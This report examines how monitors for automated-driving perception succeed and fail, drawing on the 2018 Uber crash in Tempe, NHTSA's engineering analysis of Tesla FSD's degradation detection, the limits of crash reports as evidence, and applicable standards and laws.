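On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had LiDAR, radar and cameras, and its software first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the software reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

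### The Tempe crash

The car was travelling at about 71 km/h in the right-hand lane, and the woman was crossing from the left. The table shows how the software classified her and the path it predicted for her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object (from LiDAR) | stays still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stays still |
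| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown object | alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stays still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of its class, such as following a lane for a vehicle. Whenever it changed an object's class, it discarded the earlier positions, so after each change it treated the woman as a new object with no history of movement. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

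The sensors detected her, but the system misclassified her and predicted her path wrongly. A monitor could have used two inconsistencies, the simpler of which was the changing label. Chen and colleagues designed their label check for this kind of error. By 2.6 seconds before impact, the label had changed at least four times. The NTSB's calculations suggest that full braking could still have stopped the car if it had begun about 2 seconds before impact.

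The other inconsistency is between the predicted and observed positions. The software repeatedly predicted that the object would stay still, yet the woman walked from the turning lanes into the left lane and then into the car's lane. A monitor that compared each prediction with the next observed position, whatever the label, would have detected repeated errors. These errors are probably a better warning sign than label changes, because a distant object's label may change at night without any danger, while an object that moves into the car's path matters whatever it is. The NTSB does not report how often labels changed or predictions failed for harmless objects, so the false-alarm rate of either check is unknown.

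Uber's fear of false alarms also delayed the car's response. At 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent. It then suppressed braking for one second to verify the hazard and give the human operator time to take over. Uber had added this delay because a false detection could otherwise cause a violent and unnecessary manoeuvre. The software did not alert the operator until 0.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was less than 4 metres from the woman. The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and had looked up only about a second before the crash.

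After the crash, Uber removed the delay and changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation, a later version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted a separate emergency braking system that might have compensated for the errors of Uber's software, but Uber switched it off during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, and its system avoided the collision in 17 of them. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in a track test with a dummy and a bicycle, the system also either avoided the collision or greatly reduced the car's speed.

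### Tesla's degradation detection

The Tempe car was a single prototype, but the largest public investigation of a monitor concerns a system that Tesla has installed in millions of customers' cars. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. FSD perceives the road only through cameras.

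When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced what it calls degradation detection. This monitor is meant to recognise when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras' view and to warn the driver early enough to respond. Like Aher's image-quality monitor, it checks whether the cameras have a clear view. Even a perfect version would not detect that FSD had overlooked a pedestrian in a clear image.

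The US road safety agency, NHTSA, opened a preliminary investigation in October 2024 after receiving four crash reports. In March 2026 it moved the investigation to a more detailed stage, an engineering analysis (EA26002). The document that opened the analysis, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. It defines the suspected defect as a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

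NHTSA found signs that the monitor can fail in two ways. In the crashes it reviewed, the monitor either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, also with no detection or too little warning. In each of these, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it, so perception and the monitor meant to check it had both failed in the conditions for which Tesla had built the monitor.

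A warning just before a crash is of little use because a driver who has been relying on FSD must look up, understand the scene and brake, while at 100 km/h the car covers 28 metres every second. NHTSA's public documents do not give the warning times in seconds, so they cannot be compared with the 0.2 seconds in Tempe.

### Tesla's position and the state of the investigation

Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it, but not the other six. Those three might still have happened, since an earlier warning changes the outcome only if the driver reacts to it. Nine crashes are also too few for a general estimate, because the true share among similar crashes could plausibly be anywhere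 from 7% to 70%. NHTSA's concerns also extend to the updated version.

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla described a new way of using the camera signal, "direct photon-counting". According to NHTSA, Tesla presented it as eliminating the degradation that glare causes. In March 2026, NHTSA did not yet know when the update to the monitor had reached customers or which cars had it.

On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 requests, with answers due by 12 August. The letter, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), asks for much of what a researcher would need to evaluate the monitor:

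- how many true and false alarms, and how many correct and missed non-alarms, two versions of the monitor produced
- the threshold for an alarm, and whether Tesla has changed it
- how many training and test examples show fog, glare or dust
- how much time passes between the first appearance of an obscured view, its detection, the alert and the moment when FSD hands over control
- which conditions the monitor cannot recognise at all

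NHTSA calls the two versions "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". Its questions about training data and cut-off points suggest that both are trained classifiers, although Tesla has not published how they work.

NHTSA asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. A driver who is looking elsewhere can easily miss a silent yellow message, so a monitor may correctly detect poor visibility and still not get the driver's attention. The agency also asks which changes since April 2023 were meant to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether they caused FSD to miss more real hazards. The same trade-off between unnecessary braking and missed hazards led Uber to suppress braking for a second.

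In its letter, NHTSA compares Tesla's public statements about FSD. Tesla says on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. But on the social network X, Tesla wrote that FSD can drive in "whiteout conditions", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA asks whether each statement matches what the system can do. It suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD could not handle the conditions, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

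Tesla's broader defence is that FSD reduces crashes overall. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives Tesla's figures of 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between crashes that trigger an airbag when FSD is engaged, compared with about 699,000 miles for the average US driver. Teslas driven manually with their safety features on travel about 2.1 million miles between such crashes, which reduces FSD's advantage from about sevenfold to about two and a half times. That comparison is fairer, but drivers still choose when to use FSD, and the figures describe FSD together with a human who corrects it. The figures also combine all weather conditions, so FSD could reduce crashes on average even if its monitor performed badly in low sun.

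In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the investigation as still under way. Tesla has meanwhile begun to release version 15 of FSD. *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, reports that the new version monitors the driver's attention less strictly in its faster driving profiles and adds a quiet mode with fewer visual and audible notifications. The article does not specify whether quiet mode also reduces warnings about poor visibility. If it does, drivers will be less able to step in when the system cannot see well.

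### What crash reports can and cannot establish

Nine crashes are enough to show that the monitor can fail in ordinary glare or dust on real roads. No test on recorded images could have shown this as convincingly. But the crashes do not show how often the monitor misses errors.

Crash reports alone can't show how often the monitor fails to give a timely warning. Suppose that poor visibility made FSD lose sight of a hazard 20 times, that the monitor gave a timely warning in 11 cases, and that the other nine ended in crashes. The monitor would have missed 45% of the dangerous situations. If it had missed the same nine out of 9,000, the rate would be 0.1%, but the crash reports would be identical. Crash reports also leave out cases in which the monitor gave no warning but an attentive driver braked and avoided a crash.

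Crash reports are a biased sample. When a warning comes early and the driver takes over, there is usually no crash to investigate. Crashes with late or missing warnings will therefore make up most of the sample even if the monitor usually works well. The late warnings in the crashes NHTSA reviewed are strong evidence that the monitor did not protect those drivers, but weaker evidence about its overall quality.

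False alarms are even harder to find in such records. A monitor that displayed a warning on every drive would never miss a degraded state, but drivers would soon learn to ignore it, and crash reports would not show that most of its warnings were unnecessary.

The counts that NHTSA has requested would only partly fill this gap. If they come from a test set with far more fog than real roads have, they would show how often the monitor misses fog, but not how many of its alarms on the road are justified. Estimating rates per hour of driving would require a random sample of drives, with people judging whether the cameras could see well enough.

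Even the count of nine is uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA is also analysing six more recent incidents that may be related. The public has even less information. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports on two deaths in crashes where a Tesla stood still in a live traffic lane with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether the cause was a false detection or one of several other faults that could make a car stop like this.

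### When one network turns images into driving

Most monitors in the earlier studies check a detector that outputs a list of objects. Tesla publishes no such list for FSD, so nobody outside the company can count the frames in which FSD missed a pedestrian. Tesla describes FSD as an end-to-end network, in which one large network learns to turn camera images into driving, without a separate detector that passes its results to a planner.

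To help reconstruct what happened, NHTSA has asked for videos of each crash, recreations of the display the driver would have seen, and drawings of the planned path with the relevant road users. If the display showed an empty lane where a car was standing, FSD had probably not detected the car. But a car that did appear on the display may still have had too little influence on the steering and braking, because the display and the driving are separate outputs of the system.

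A monitor for an end-to-end system needs a different definition of error. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018), Hecker, Dai and Van Gool defined error as how far the system's manoeuvres differ from a human driver's. They trained a network to drive from camera images, ran it on recordings of human drivers, and measured this difference. They then trained a second model to predict the difference from the scene, so that the car could warn its driver before a difficult place. The method needs no labelled pedestrians, because the human driver's behaviour serves as the label.

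The difference between the network's driving and the human driver's is only a rough measure of danger. If the human passes a parked van on the left and the network waits behind it, the difference is large even though both choices are safe. When the network brakes for a child half a second later than the human, the difference is brief, but the delay may be fatal.

More recent results are mixed. In the audit by Advani and colleagues, a monitor that used the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path did better than one that used the driving network's internal features. This is encouraging for end-to-end cars because an outside party could run such a monitor without access to the network's internals. But the monitor performed close to chance among sharp turns, so it would be little help to a driver who wants to know whether a particular turn is going wrong.

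The method of Marques and colleagues also suits end-to-end cars, since it needs only the camera image and the planned path. But it flagged about half of the safe paths, which is too often for a car to hand over control each time. The methods in both studies check the path, so a driver could not tell from an alarm whether the network had failed to detect a person or had detected them and planned badly.

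Driver interventions could also provide labels, and Tesla has far more of them than any university. The seconds before each takeover could serve as an example of a failure. Sözcü reports Tesla's claim that a new visual component in version 15 improves the rate of safety-critical interventions 25-fold, but Tesla has not explained how it calculated this. Interventions are also imperfect labels, because some drivers take over when the car is too slow for them, and drivers don't correct errors they don't notice. A failure predictor trained on such data would learn least about the errors that both the network and the driver miss, as happened in Tempe.

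### What standards and laws require

No major standard or law limits the share of perception errors that a car's monitor may miss. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but isn't capable enough, such as a camera that cannot cope with glare. It calls for manufacturers to keep looking for such hazards after the cars are on sale. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles and includes measures during operation. Both leave the choice of monitor to the manufacturer, and neither is binding unless a law or contract makes it so. Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not bind carmakers, but EU lawmakers must take its requirements into account in future vehicle rules. The UN's rules are more specific. Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a car to check itself for failures and to detect conditions that shorten its sensors' range. The global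 rules of June 2026 cover fully automated driving, while FSD (Supervised) counts as driver assistance and falls under another UN regulation, No. 171, in countries that apply it. The United States applies neither No. 157 nor No. 171. NHTSA's letter to Tesla rests instead on the agency's general power to investigate defects, with fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day if Tesla does not answer fully and on time.
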